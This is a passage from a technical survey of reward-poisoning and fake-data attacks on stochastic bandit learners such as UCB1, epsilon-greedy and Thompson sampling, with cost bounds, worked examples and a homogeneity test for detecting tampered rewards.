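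Exp3's regret guarantee explains why it is vulnerable. Take two arms with rewards between 0 and 1, where the better arm has a mean of 0.8 and the target a mean of 0.5. Each time the learner plays the better arm, the attacker changes its reward to 0, so the target appears better by 0.5. Exp3's regret on the observed rewards is at most √(2TN ln N), or about 1,665 over a million rounds, so it plays the other arm at most about 3,330 times on average. The attacker therefore changes rewards by an expected total of at most about 2,660, and the learner chooses the target in more than 99.6% of rounds on average.

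The total alteration here grows as √T. But if the target's rewards are already at the lowest permitted value, the attacker can't make the other arm look worse and has to raise the target's rewards instead. Raising each of them by a small amount ρ takes a total alteration of up to ρT over the run. Exp3 then plays the other arm up to order √T/ρ times, and each of those plays may need a further alteration. The two amounts balance at ρ = T^(−1/4), for a total of order T^(3/4). This is still sublinear, but far more than is needed to steer the three simpler learners with unlimited alterations.

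Zuo cites a general result by He and colleagues that helps explain the difference. If a learner has regret R(T) without corruption, a strong attacker can force linear regret with total corruption of the same order as R(T). Exp3 has a worst-case regret guarantee of order √T instead of log T, so attacking it may require more corruption, but it may also lose more reward when nobody is attacking. Ma and Zhou leave open how to defend learners with sublinear regret against an attacker who wants to promote a particular arm.

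### Fake samples while the learner is running

All of these attackers can change genuine rewards. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, argue that attacking through fake accounts is more realistic. For example, someone attacking a restaurant app cannot rewrite thousands of real reviews but can add false ones. Their attacker only adds fake records, each with an arm and a reward within the valid range. The learner treats these records as genuine, so each one changes the arm's average reward, adds one to its number of plays and advances the round counter. The attacker's effort is measured mainly by the number of fake records.

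Since no single record can be extreme, the attacker needs many of them. Against UCB, the attacker waits until a non-target arm has about log T/δ₀² plays, where δ₀ is a constant the attacker chooses, and then adds records with the lowest valid reward until

μ̂_i ≤ μ̂_K − 2β(N_K) − 3σδ₀.

The arm now has enough plays for its bonus to stay below 3σδ₀ until round T, so UCB doesn't return to it. With T = 1,000,000 and δ₀ = 0.2, the attacker waits for 346 plays. If the arm's average is then 0.7, bringing it down to the required 0.2 with ratings of 0 takes 865 fake records. In general, the number of fake records per arm is of order log T, provided the target's mean is far enough above the lowest valid reward.

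The attack on Thompson sampling has the same form, but Zeng and colleagues replace 3σδ₀ with a larger allowance for the random draws, which grows as √(log T) in the theorem. For ten arms, a million rounds, δ = 0.05 and δ₀ = 0.2, this allowance is 8.7, compared with 0.3 for UCB when rewards are clicks. The target's mean would have to exceed the lowest reward by more than 8.7, which is impossible when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

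The large allowance doesn't mean that Thompson sampling is safe. It is large because the proof covers the case where the learner has played the target only once. If the learner has played the target many times, the allowance needed in this example falls to about 0.44. The UCB theorem as stated is also too demanding for clicks, since it requires the target's mean to exceed the lowest reward by at least 3β(1), or 5.4 here. Zeng and colleagues note that a weaker condition, checked when the attacker adds the records, is enough.

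One test of the UCB attack used ratings for ten films, with the least popular as the target. The learner chose that film in 99.68% of a million rounds, but in only 0.02% when the same number of fake records were added at random times. Splitting the records into batches of at most ten, with waiting periods between them, worked as well as adding them all at once.

### Poisoned data from before the start

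*Beyond Reward Suppression*, published in October 2026, limits the attacker further. Many systems start a bandit learner with historical data, which is called a warm start. In the paper's model, the attacker can add fake records to that data but cannot interfere once the learner is running. The rewards in the fake records must again be valid, and the size of the attack is the number of fake records.

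The hardest case for the attacker is a target whose mean is close to the lowest valid reward. Genuine rewards will keep pulling its average down, and the attacker can't return to correct this. Holding the average at ρ above the lowest reward takes about Tρ/R favourable records, where R is the width of the reward range, because these records have to offset up to T genuine rewards. The attacker must also keep every other arm below that level, and the three learners differ in what this requires.

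For UCB, each competing arm needs enough records for its bonus to fit below ρ, which takes about 9σ² log T/ρ² of them. Thompson sampling is similar because the standard deviation of its draws also shrinks as 1/√N_i. A higher ρ makes the first part of the attack more expensive and the second part cheaper. At the best compromise, the total for either learner is of order

T^(2/3) · (N log T)^(1/3),

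with two thirds of the fake records praising the target and one third disparaging its competitors.

For epsilon-greedy, extra records don't reduce exploration, but the attacker knows roughly how much to expect. If uniform draws select a competing arm at most B times, about RB/ρ unfavourable records keep its average low enough. Since B is of order log T, the total number of records is only of order √(TN log T), split equally between the target and its competitors.

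For two arms with click rewards, a million rounds, δ = 0.05 and C = 3, the leading terms of these bounds are about 59,000 fake records for UCB, 76,000 for Thompson sampling and 15,000 for epsilon-greedy. Epsilon-greedy needs the fewest fake records here, although it takes the most tampering to steer in long runs with unlimited alterations. The attacker can let it keep exploring, as long as the bad records prepared in advance outweigh the rewards that exploration will produce.

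The table compares how the cost grows in each model when the number of arms is fixed.

| What the attacker can do | UCB1 | Thompson sampling | Epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter genuine rewards without limit (total change) | √(log T) | √(log T) | log T |
| Add valid fake records during the run (number of records) | log T | log T, if the target is far enough above the lowest reward | log T, by a general theorem |
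| Add valid fake records before the run, target near the lowest reward (number of records) | T^(2/3)(log T)^(1/3) | T^(2/3)(log T)^(1/3) | √(T log T) |

In the warm-start model, only the UCB result has a matching lower bound, so it may be possible to attack epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling with less corruption than their upper bounds. In long runs, attacking epsilon-greedy still takes less corruption than attacking UCB, because epsilon-greedy's upper bound grows more slowly than UCB's lower bound. If the target's mean is well above the lowest reward, the corruption needed against UCB falls to order N log T.

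*Beyond Reward Suppression* tested the UCB and Thompson sampling attacks on film ratings, with a target film that only 11 of 669 raters had liked. In every run, both learners chose that film in every round after deployment. The analysis assumes that the history contains only a few genuine records per arm. A longer history would make the averages harder to shift, but it would also reduce the uncertainty that makes UCB and Thompson sampling explore. The net effect on how much poisoning the attack needs is not yet known.

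## An attacker who must act before the arm is drawn

Most of the attacks described so far depend on seeing which arm the learner has chosen. An attacker who must act before the draw can't know which arm a randomising learner will choose, so randomness is most likely to protect the learner in this setting.

### The order of moves

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced this weak attacker. In their model, each round has four steps:

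1. The learner sets a probability for each arm.
2. The environment draws a clean reward for every arm.
3. The attacker may change the reward of any arm. At this point the attacker knows the probabilities, the clean rewards and everything that happened in earlier rounds.
4. The learner draws its arm and receives that arm's reward, changed or not.

A strong attacker acts after the arm is drawn, while a weak attacker must act before. This makes no difference against UCB1, because a weak attacker who knows the past data can compute the next arm and change only that arm's reward. The same is true for any deterministic learner, so a weak attacker can do anything a strong attacker can with the same total change to the rewards.

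Against a randomised learner, the weak attacker must commit to a change for each arm the learner might draw. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) states this condition in general form. Lykouris and colleagues count the largest of these changes as each round's corruption, even if the learner draws a different arm.

Acting before the arm is drawn can require much larger changes to the rewards. In the earlier million-round example, a strong attacker steered epsilon-greedy by changing rewards by about 39 units in total. A weak attacker using the same method would have to lower the better arm's reward by one unit in nearly every round, for a total of almost a million, because a uniform draw could select that arm at any time. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar comparison to explain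 why the two kinds of attacker differ so much in power.

The timing itself matters less than it seems, though. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* that a strong attacker could also write down a plan before the draw, such as "if the learner plays arm 1, subtract 1". The learner would receive the same rewards. The only difference is that a strong attacker's corruption is measured by the changes that reach the learner, while a weak attacker's is measured by the largest change in the plan.

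Randomness can therefore protect a learner only if attackers must use some of their attack budget on changes that never reach it. Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, consider the strong attacker more realistic, because a malicious user of a recommendation system sees the recommendation before giving feedback. The weak attacker is a better model of someone who has to bribe the customers of several restaurants before knowing which one an app will recommend.

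Where the weak model does apply, randomness has a proven advantage in linear bandits, in which d numbers describe each arm and the mean reward is a linear function of them. Liu and colleagues prove that a weak attacker can cause any deterministic learner regret of order d times the attack budget. A suitable randomised learner reduces this to √d times the budget, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100, that is a tenfold difference. However, that learner was built for the purpose, so the result doesn't show that epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling have the same advantage.

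### An attack that ignores the learner's choices

Xu, Kumar and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, found a way to steer all three learners without seeing a single choice. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the attack has three phases:

1. For L₁ rounds, the attacker sets the reward of every arm to 0.
2. For the next L₂ rounds, the attacker sets the target's reward to 1 and every other reward to 0.
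3. For the rest of the run, the attacker does nothing.

Here the attack cost is the number of corrupted rounds, L₁ + L₂. A round counts as corrupted if the attacker changes the reward of any arm, whether or not the learner draws that arm. No reward changes by more than 1, so the total change to the rewards the learner receives is at most L₁ + L₂.

Unlike the attacks in earlier sections, this one begins by lowering the target's rewards too, so that the learner collects many zeros from the other arms. If the target gave a reward of 1 from the start, the learner would soon stop playing the other arms, and a few good rewards later could outweigh the few bad ones it had received from each. While every arm gives 0, no arm looks better than the others, so the learner keeps playing them all. Phase 2 then makes the target stand out. By the time the attacker stops, the learner mostly plays the target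 and rarely plays the arms whose averages are wrong.

In a two-armed example, the arms have means of 0.9 and 0.8, the attacker targets the worse arm, and the run lasts 50,000 rounds. Xu and colleagues use a version of UCB with the bonus √(log T / N_i). In phase 1, which lasts 34 rounds, the learner alternates between the arms and receives 17 rewards of 0 from each. The better arm then has an average of 0 and a bonus of √(10.82/17), for a total of 0.798. In phase 2, which lasts 66 rounds, the target returns a reward of 1 each time, which raises its average to 66/83, or about 0.80.

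After that, the target's genuine rewards keep its average near 0.80, and its bonus puts its total slightly above that. The better arm's total stays at 0.798 because it changes only when the learner plays that arm. The learner therefore keeps playing the target until the run ends, and the 17 false zeros from the better arm are never corrected.

### Mean-based learners

Xu and colleagues trace the weakness to a property that many bandit algorithms share. They call a learner mean-based if it meets three conditions:

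1. The probability of choosing each arm depends only on the arms' averages μ̂_i and play counts N_i.
2. If one arm's average rises and everything else stays the same, the learner doesn't become less likely to choose that arm.
3. If an arm does not have the highest average, a higher play count with the same average doesn't make the learner more likely to choose it.

UCB1 qualifies. It needs the round number t as well as the averages and counts, but t is the sum of the counts plus one. An arm's total, which is its average plus a bonus, rises with its average, and the bonus shrinks as the arm's count grows.

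Epsilon-greedy also qualifies. An arm without the highest average is chosen with probability ε_t/N. This probability can only fall as the arm's play count rises, because a higher count means a later round and a smaller ε_t. If the arm's average becomes the highest, its probability rises to 1 − ε_t + ε_t/N.

For Gaussian Thompson sampling with two arms, suppose arm i's average is G below the target's. The learner chooses arm i with probability

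Φ( −G / √(1/N_i + 1/N_K) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This falls when G or N_i increases, as the definition requires.

Xu and colleagues also attack a version of Thompson sampling for rewards of 0 or 1. It draws a value for each arm from a Beta distribution with parameters S_i + 1 and N_i − S_i + 1, where S_i is the number of 1s received in N_i plays. They count this version as mean-based, but it can break the third condition when averages are high. An arm with 9 successes in 10 plays has a 26% chance of a draw above 0.91. With 18 successes in 20 plays, the chance rises to 29% although the average is the same, because the prior pulls the draws down less. This exception gives the learner little protection, since the attack drives the averages of the target's rivals towards 0, where further zeros always lower the draws. Xu and colleagues also prove a separate theorem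 for this version.

### Why every mean-based learner is vulnerable

The general theorem covers any mean-based learner whose regret is sublinear without corruption. For each such learner, there is some bandit problem in which a weak attacker can force linear regret by corrupting only o(T) rounds.

Xu (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Robust Learning in Multi-Arm Bandit Problems*, gives the full proof, which compares three problems with two arms each:

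- In the attacked problem, the target has mean μ_K, the other arm is better, and the attacker carries out all three phases.
- In the obvious problem, the other arm always pays 0 and the target always pays 1. The attacker corrupts only the first L₁ rounds, setting both rewards to 0.
- In the clean problem, there is no attacker. The other arm always pays μ_K/4 and the target always pays μ_K/2.

When every reward is 0, at least one of the two arms has a probability of at least one half of receiving at least half of the plays. The proof first chooses such an arm to be the better one in the attacked problem, so phase 1 is likely to give it at least L₁/2 zeros.

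During phase 2, the learner receives the same rewards as in the obvious problem. If it kept playing the arm with reward 0, it would have linear regret in that problem after only L₁ corrupted rounds, and the theorem would already hold. Otherwise it must start playing the target fairly quickly. A sublinear L₂ then gives the target enough plays that, with high probability, its average reward stays above μ_K/2 for the rest of the run.

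The clean problem shows what happens in phase 3. The learner has sublinear regret there, so with probability at least one half it plays the worse arm no more than k times by the time the target has T/2 plays, for some k that is o(T). The attacker chooses L₁ = (8/μ_K − 2)k, which gives the better arm in the attacked problem at least (4/μ_K − 1)k zeros. Even if its next k rewards are all 1, its average only reaches

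k / ( (4/μ_K − 1)k + k ) = μ_K/4.

Until then, the better arm in the attacked problem looks no better than the worse arm in the clean problem and has been played more often. The target looks at least as good as it does in the clean problem. By the second and third conditions, the learner is no more likely to choose the better arm in the attacked problem than the worse arm in the clean one. With constant probability, it therefore plays the target T/2 times before it plays the better arm k more times. Its regret is linear, although the attacker has corrupted only o(T) rounds.

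Xu puts the expected regret at T/16 or more in an example where μ_K = 1/2 and a better arm has mean 1. The constant looks slightly too high, because three independent events of probability 1/2, followed by a loss of 1/2 in each of T/2 rounds, give T/32. The regret is linear in T either way.

This argument applies whether or not the learner randomises. A learner with sublinear regret must rarely draw arms that look bad, and a mean-based learner can't distinguish a bad arm from one whose rewards were low only while the attacker was active.

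### How much corruption each learner needs

The general theorem guarantees linear regret on some problem, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the attacker can control the learner on a given problem. For the three learners, Xu and colleagues prove that the attack makes the learner play the target arm in all but o(T) rounds, provided the target's mean is not too small. The bounds below apply both to the number of corrupted rounds and to the number of rounds in which the learner plays another arm.

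| Learner | Bound on corrupted rounds | Chance of failure, at most |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | O(N log T / μ_K²) | 1/T |
| Epsilon-greedy with fixed ε | Õ(εT/μ_K + N) | (2N + 2)/T |
| Thompson sampling with Beta draws | O(N log T / μ_K²) | (2N + 1)/T |

The Õ hides logarithmic factors. For UCB, the bound grows with T at the same rate that Rangi and colleagues found when altered rewards must stay between 0 and 1, as expected for a deterministic learner. More importantly, Thompson sampling, which is randomized, has a bound of the same order.

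Attacking epsilon-greedy takes more corruption because the attacker has to supply enough zeros in advance to outweigh the genuine rewards from the learner's uniform draws. With ε fixed at about T^(−1/3), a common choice when the learner doesn't know the gaps, the bound is of order T^(2/3)/μ_K. That is far more than log T, but as a fraction of the T rounds it still tends to zero as T grows. With the shrinking schedule from earlier sections, the same reasoning suggests that corruption of order log T would be enough. The proof assumes that the learner breaks ties at random. A learner that always played the lowest-numbered arm in a tie would collect most of its phase 1 zeros from that arm.

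The target's mean matters because the target's average returns to μ_K once the attacker stops, and the other arms must look worse than that until the end of the run. Suppose the news site described earlier uses UCB for a million showings, and the target is headline 3, with a click rate of 10%. In phase 1, each headline must get log T/μ_K² showings without a click, which is about 1,382 each and 4,145 in all. Phase 2 takes about 154 more, so the attacker corrupts 0.43% of the run. If the target's click rate were 1%, phase 1 alone would take 41% of the run.

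For Thompson sampling, the same example suggests that the bound is loose. After n zeros and no successes, a Beta draw exceeds 0.10 with probability 0.9^(n+1). With 131 zeros, this probability is below one in a million per round, while UCB needed 1,382 zeros. The calculation leaves out noise in the target's average, but nothing in it suggests that Thompson sampling's random draws make a blind attack harder.

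The attacker does not have to know μ_K beforehand. It can keep Phase 1 running while it estimates μ_K from the clean rewards, and use the estimate to set the lengths of the phases. Xu and colleagues show that the corruption needed grows at the same rate in T as when μ_K is known.

### The simulations

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on all three learners, using the two-arm problem from the UCB example above.

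| Learner | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Share of the run corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 34 rounds | 66 rounds | 0.2% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 150 rounds | 150 rounds | 0.6% |
| Thompson sampling | 34 rounds | 66 rounds | 0.2% |

Without the attack, all three learners almost always played the better arm. Under attack, UCB stopped choosing it in phase 2 and hardly ever chose it again. Thompson sampling's chance of drawing the better arm fell to nearly zero after phase 1 and stayed there. Epsilon-greedy played the better arm only when a uniform draw selected it.

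These results fit the theory, but a single problem can't show how widely the attack works. A target mean of 0.8 also makes the attacker's task easy. The simulations don't test a target that rarely gives any reward, which is the case where the theory predicts trouble for the attacker.

### Which rewards the learner counts

A small change to epsilon-greedy defeats this attack without changing how much the learner randomises. The modified learner computes its averages only from the rewards of its uniform draws. It is no longer mean-based, because it ignores most of the rewards an ordinary average would include.

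On the simulated problem, with ε = 0.01 and 300 corrupted rounds, the ordinary version receives about 75 zeros from the better arm in phase 1. Later uniform draws add about 250 genuine rewards from that arm, but these raise its average to only 0.69 by the end of the run, still below the target's average of about 0.80.

The modified version makes about 500 uniform draws, and only about three of them fall in the corrupted rounds. Those few draws lower the better arm's average by roughly 0.005, far less than the gap of 0.1. The attacker corrupts 0.6% of the rounds and so, on average, 0.6% of the data the learner uses. In the ordinary version, the corrupted rounds supply almost a quarter of the better arm's rewards.

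Xu proves that this version's regret is at most of order N^(1/3)T^(2/3) plus the number of corrupted rounds, up to logarithmic factors. When nobody is attacking, this bound is much worse than the logarithmic regret of ordinary UCB. Some randomised learners also withstand weak attackers, including Exp3, which weights each reward by the inverse of the probability of drawing its arm.

A learner that explores on a fixed timetable and discards all other rewards is still easy to steer, because the attacker knows which rounds to corrupt. The modified epsilon-greedy resists a weak attacker because its exploration is random and its later choices don't affect which rewards it counts. Ordinary epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling also randomise, but once a false average makes them avoid an arm, they collect too few new rewards from it to correct the average.

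## A test for tampered rewards, and how it limits attacks on UCB1 and epsilon-greedy

In all the attacks so far, the learner accepts every reward as genuine, but it could check them. All rewards from one arm of a stochastic bandit come from the same distribution, and an attacker who lowers them by varying amounts tends to leave averages that no single distribution would produce. In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, Wang and colleagues add a test for such averages to UCB1 and epsilon-greedy, and work out what a strong attacker can still do without triggering it. They adapted the idea from Buishand's 1982 paper on checking rainfall records.

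### The homogeneity test

Each time the learner plays arm i, it updates the arm's average and computes the interval

(μ̂_i − β(N_i), μ̂_i + β(N_i)).

Without tampering, the true mean μ_i should lie inside every interval the learner has computed for arm i. The test flags an attack when the intervals of any one arm have no point in common. The learner can check this by storing only two numbers per arm, the highest lower end and the lowest upper end so far, and testing whether the first has reached the second.

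In the earlier example of the attack by Jun and colleagues, with two arms and σ = 1, the attacker changed the first reward of arm 1 from 1.4 to −5.95. Since β(1) is 3.12, the arm's first interval runs from −9.07 to −2.83. Against epsilon-greedy with C = 3, arm 1 gets its twentieth play around round 1,900 on average. By then the attacker no longer needs a wide margin and holds the arm's average near −0.3, which gives an interval from about −1.3 to 0.7. This interval doesn't overlap with the first, so the test detects the attack by around round 1,900 at the latest.

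The chance of a false alarm is at most δ over the whole run, however often the learner checks. When nobody is attacking, all the averages stay within their radii of the true means with probability at least 1 − δ. Every interval for arm i then contains μ_i, so the intervals have a common point and the test raises no alarm.

Wang and colleagues call an attack stealthy if the test flags it with probability at most δ in every environment. The learner would then have no more reason to suspect an attack than if there were none.

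### Why UCB1 resists an undetected attack

Suppose the learner plays arm 1 first, and arm 1 isn't the target. Let r_1 be the first reward that the learner observes. As long as the test hasn't flagged anything, the arm's first interval overlaps with all its later ones, so

μ̂_1 > r_1 − β(1) − β(N_1).

The attacker can't push the arm's observed average below this floor without triggering the alarm. As the arm gets more plays, β(N_1) shrinks and the floor rises towards r_1 − β(1). If this limit is above the target's true mean, arm 1 will eventually look better than the target. The outcome therefore depends on whether the first-reward gap, r_1 − μ_K, exceeds β(1).

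Let D be the distance between the first-reward gap and β(1). Wang and colleagues prove that if the gap exceeds β(1) and the test flags nothing, then with probability at least 1 − 1/T³ UCB1 plays the target at most

max{ 3C(T)/D, 81σ² log T / D², (π²N/(3δ))^(2/5) }

times in T rounds. The attack cost C(T) would have to grow in proportion to T for the target to get most of the plays, so no undetected attack can succeed.

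The proof supposes that the target already has this many plays and asks whether UCB1 could choose it again. Three things could make the target look better than it is, and each adds at most D/3:

- The attacker can raise the target's rewards, but a total change of C(T) spread over at least 3C(T)/D plays moves the average by at most D/3.
- The target's bonus is at most D/3 after 81σ² log T / D² plays.
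- The clean average can be too high by luck. With that many plays, the chance that it is D/3 or more above the true mean is at most T^(−4.5).

The target's total is therefore below μ_K + D, except with that small probability. Even if arm 1 has very few plays and a low floor, its bonus, 3σ√(log t / N_1), is larger than β(N_1) once t exceeds (π²N/(3δ))^(2/5). Adding the bonus to the floor then gives a total above r_1 − β(1), which equals μ_K + D, so UCB1 ranks arm 1 above the target.

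Wang and colleagues simulate ten arms with σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, which makes β(1) about 0.36. If the first reward is 0.72 above the target's mean, D is also 0.36. Over 10,000 rounds, the number of times UCB1 plays the target is then at most the larger of 58 and 8.3 times the total change to the rewards. To get 9,000 plays undetected, an attacker would have to change the rewards by a total of more than 1,000.

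### Why epsilon-greedy needs its uniform draws

Epsilon-greedy has no exploration bonus to offset a low floor. When it exploits, it compares only the averages, so without uniform draws an attacker could hold arm 1's average at its floor after a few plays and keep it below the target's. The uniform draws prevent this because they keep returning the learner to arm 1, and each extra play narrows the radius and raises the floor.

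Once β(N_1) falls to D/3, arm 1's average must be at least 2D/3 above μ_K. The target has no bonus either, so luck and tampering together can raise its average to at most 2D/3 above μ_K. Epsilon-greedy then stops choosing the target when it exploits, and plays it only when a uniform draw selects it.

The resulting bound has the same terms in C(T) and σ² log T as the bound for UCB1. It also allows for the target's own uniform draws, roughly C log(T/(CN)) of them, and for the wait until arm 1 has enough plays. If a is the number of plays at which the radius equals D/3, the main term for this wait is

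e^(5a/9 − 1) · C²N² log T.

Wang and colleagues prove this for C ≥ 3, with a failure probability of at most η + 1/T^3.5 + 1/log T, where η is a small number that the analyst chooses. The 1/log T term is still 11% at 10,000 rounds and 7% at a million.

In the ten-arm setting with D = 0.36, a is about 17. With C = 3, the waiting term is 3.8 million times log T, so the bound gives no useful limit for runs shorter than about 70 million rounds. Most of the waiting term's size comes from loose estimates in the proof. Uniform draws and the initial play give arm 1 its 17 plays by about round 3,200 on average.

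As with the attack cost, epsilon-greedy is protected because its uniform draws continue whatever rewards it receives, and exploring on a fixed schedule would give the same protection. UCB1 gets equivalent protection from its exploration bonus, without any randomness. The threshold for the first-reward gap is the same for both learners.

### How often the protection applies

The first reward is partly random, so the same problem can be protected in one run and open to attack in the next. The table shows the chances of each outcome in the ten-arm setting, with normally distributed rewards and an untampered first reward. The last column gives the guaranteed minimum chance of detecting an attack that succeeds 95% of the time, in very long runs.

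| True gap between arm 1 and the target | Chance that the first-reward gap exceeds β(1) | Guaranteed chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18, or β(1)/2 | 4% | none |
| 0.36, or β(1) | 50% | 45% |
| 0.72, or 2β(1) | over 99.9% | 95% |

The detection figures follow from two corollaries of the bounds. Take an attack that fails with probability at most p in every sufficiently long run. If the first-reward gap is above the threshold and the test flags nothing, the attack almost certainly fails, so such runs can make up only about a share p of the total. All other undetected runs have a first-reward gap near or below the threshold. For any small margin Δ₀ > 0, the chance of detection in long runs is therefore at least about

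1 − p − P(first-reward gap ≤ β(1) + Δ₀).

For UCB1, the exact version divides p by 1 − 1/T³. For epsilon-greedy, it divides p by one minus the failure probability given above. (The corollary for epsilon-greedy has T^3.5 in place of 1/T^3.5, but the proof has the correct term.)

A learner can't improve its protection much by adjusting δ. A smaller δ means fewer false alarms but wider intervals, which let the attacker alter rewards more without being detected. With δ = 0.001, β(1) rises to 0.46, and the chance of protection at a true gap of 0.36 drops from 50% to 17%. With δ = 0.2, that chance rises to 66%, but up to one in five untampered runs could end in a false alarm.

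The bound also depends on the gap between the target and the first arm played, which need not be the best arm. If the learner starts with an arm worse than the target, the bound gives no protection, however good the best arm is. If the ten true means are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and the target is a random suboptimal arm, the first-reward gap exceeds β(1) in only about 44% of cases.

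### When the first-reward gap is too small

Wang and colleagues prove that if the first-reward gap is below β(1), an undetected attack can succeed against both learners. D is β(1) minus this gap, and Δ_{1i} is the difference between the true means of arm 1 and arm i.

Against UCB1, the attacker makes the learner play the target in all but O(log T) rounds, with a probability that approaches 1 − η as T grows. For a suitable choice of the attack's one free parameter, the cost is of order

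(σ²/D²) · (N + Σ|Δ_{1i}|) · log T + DN.

Against epsilon-greedy, the probability of success is at least 1 − 3η and the cost is of order

(N + Σ|Δ_{1i}| + σ⁴/D⁴) · log T.

The sums leave out arm 1 and the target arm. As the first-reward gap approaches β(1), both attacks have to change the rewards by a larger total amount, and the increase is steeper for epsilon-greedy. Halving D multiplies the σ²/D² factor for UCB1 by four and the σ⁴/D⁴ term for epsilon-greedy by sixteen.

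In the ten-arm setting, with a first-reward gap of 0.18, η = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, the theorem guarantees that the attacker can make UCB1 play the target at least 9,940 times. For epsilon-greedy with C = 3, the guarantee is about 9,390 plays. Most of the difference comes from the uniform draws and from the early rounds, when the target's average is still unreliable.

Earlier research had found another way in which the problem itself determines whether an attack can work. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, study linear bandits, where all arms share one set of unknown weights for their features. In one example, the target has features (0, 1), the other two arms have features (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and the true means are 1, 3 and 1. The features of the other two arms add up to four times the target's. If a learner estimates the target's mean correctly,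 its estimates for the other two must therefore add up to 4, so at least one of them is higher than the target's. No attack with sublinear cost can steer the standard algorithm LinUCB to the target here, but without the third arm an attack becomes possible. In an ordinary bandit the arms share no weights, so without a test every problem is open to attack. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, extend the criterion to linear Markov decision processes, where actions also change the situation the learner faces next. They tried it on learned linear versions of three simulated control tasks. Depending on the task and the measure, attacks succeeded in 97–100% of the cases that the criterion classed as vulnerable and failed in 88–95% of those it classed as robust. This kind of protection depends only on the problem, whereas protection from the homogeneity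 test also depends on the random value of the first reward.

### The guarantee depends on a genuine first reward

Wang and colleagues' bounds use the first reward that the learner observes. They describe this reward as outside anyone's control, but their model allows the attacker to alter it in round 1. If the attacker lowers it enough, the first-reward gap falls below β(1) and the bounds no longer apply. The test can't flag this change when it happens because it has no earlier average for comparison. In the proof of a related theorem, Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker does not alter each arm's first reward.

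An attacker might leave the reward in round 1 unaltered because the learner hasn't played the target, so the attacker has no data on the target's mean and can't tell how large a change is necessary. This is a weak safeguard, since a rough idea of how low the target's mean could be is enough to choose a large enough change. If the learner plays the target first, the attacker sees one of its rewards before having to alter anything.

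The test compares an arm's averages with one another, not with the true mean, so it can detect that an arm's rewards have changed but not that they have been wrong by the same amount from the start. It also can't flag the attack on UCB1 that needs the least tampering. That attack lowers an arm's first reward so far that the learner never plays the arm again, and the test has nothing to compare when an arm has been played only once.

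Epsilon-greedy does better against this attack because its uniform draws keep making it play the arm. In the earlier example with σ = Δ = 1, an attacker who lowers the first reward by 12 units would normally trigger the alarm by the arm's third play. The uniform draws don't help against a constant distortion, because the new rewards are wrong by the same amount as the old ones.

The test is most useful against an attacker who arrives late. The argument for the floor also works with a later average, so r_1 can be replaced by the arm's average after n plays, and β(1) by β(n). More genuine data before the attack makes the radius smaller and the floor higher.

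The original bound never protects the news site with three headlines, because a click is worth at most 1, so the first-reward gap is always below 1, while β(1) is 1.63. But suppose UCB1 has shown headline 1 a thousand times without tampering, and 30% of the readers clicked. The lower end of the interval is then 0.20, twice the true click rate of headline 3. From then on, an undetected attacker must change the rewards by a total of more than 900 clicks to get headline 3 more than about 27,000 showings in a million.

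An alarm doesn't repair the damage by itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that the learner could restart its estimates, but they leave the choice of response open. A restart would produce a new first reward. In the ten-arm setting with a true gap of 0.36, each restart would have a 50% chance of leaving the learner unprotected, so an attacker could keep triggering the alarm until a restart produced a low enough first reward.

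### What the simulations tested

Wang and colleagues ran simulations with ten arms over 10,000 rounds and with thirty arms over 20,000 rounds, repeating each 20 times. Rewards were normally distributed with σ = 0.1, and δ and η were both 0.05. They used the attack by Jun and colleagues as a baseline.

The test flagged the baseline attack on UCB1 with high probability in experiments where the true gap between arm 1 and the target ranged from β(1)/8 to 64β(1) (0.045 to 23 with ten arms). The theory guarantees detection only for large gaps, so the attack was easier to detect than the theory guarantees. The test usually flagged it soon after the learner had played every arm once.

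Detection came so early because the baseline attack tends to lower an arm's average too far between its first and second plays. The attack works from the target's average, so it leaves an arm's first reward unchanged if the learner plays that arm before the target. On the arm's second play, the attacker pulls its average at least 2β(N_K) below the target's, which is 0.72 if the target has been played once. But the test allows the average to fall by only β(1) + β(2), or 0.64, between those two plays. Even with no true gap between the arms, the baseline attack would typically set off the alarm.

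A second experiment compared the baseline with the undetected attack at true gaps of β(1)/2, β(1) and 2β(1), counting plays of the target only until the test raised the alarm. The test flagged the baseline early at all three gaps, but it didn't flag the undetected attack, which continued to the end of the run.

Wang and colleagues' third experiment tested the threshold most clearly, by setting the first-reward gap to 20% below or above β(1). Plays of the target rose in proportion to the number of rounds when the gap was below the threshold, and the attack failed when it was above. For UCB1 with ten arms and a gap above the threshold, the theoretical bound is about 1,400 plays of the target in 10,000 rounds, provided the attack cost stays below about 35.

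The results for epsilon-greedy are much less informative. Wang and colleagues set C to 500, which they say was only for convenience in presenting the results. With this value, the learner explores in each of the first 5,000 rounds with ten arms and each of the first 15,000 with thirty. At the end of the run, it still explores 50% of the time with ten arms and 75% with thirty. On average, it exploits in only about 1,530 of the 10,000 rounds with ten arms and 690 of the 20,000 with thirty, so even a perfect attack could make it play the target in only about 24% and 7% of rounds, respectively. A steady rise in plays of the target is also weak evidence of an attack, since uniform draws alone would produce one.

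The theorem for epsilon-greedy doesn't cover these runs either, because it leaves out an initial period of at least 5CN rounds. That is 25,000 rounds with ten arms and 75,000 with thirty, which is longer than the runs. A longer simulation with C = 3 would better test whether the uniform draws protect the learner as the theory predicts.

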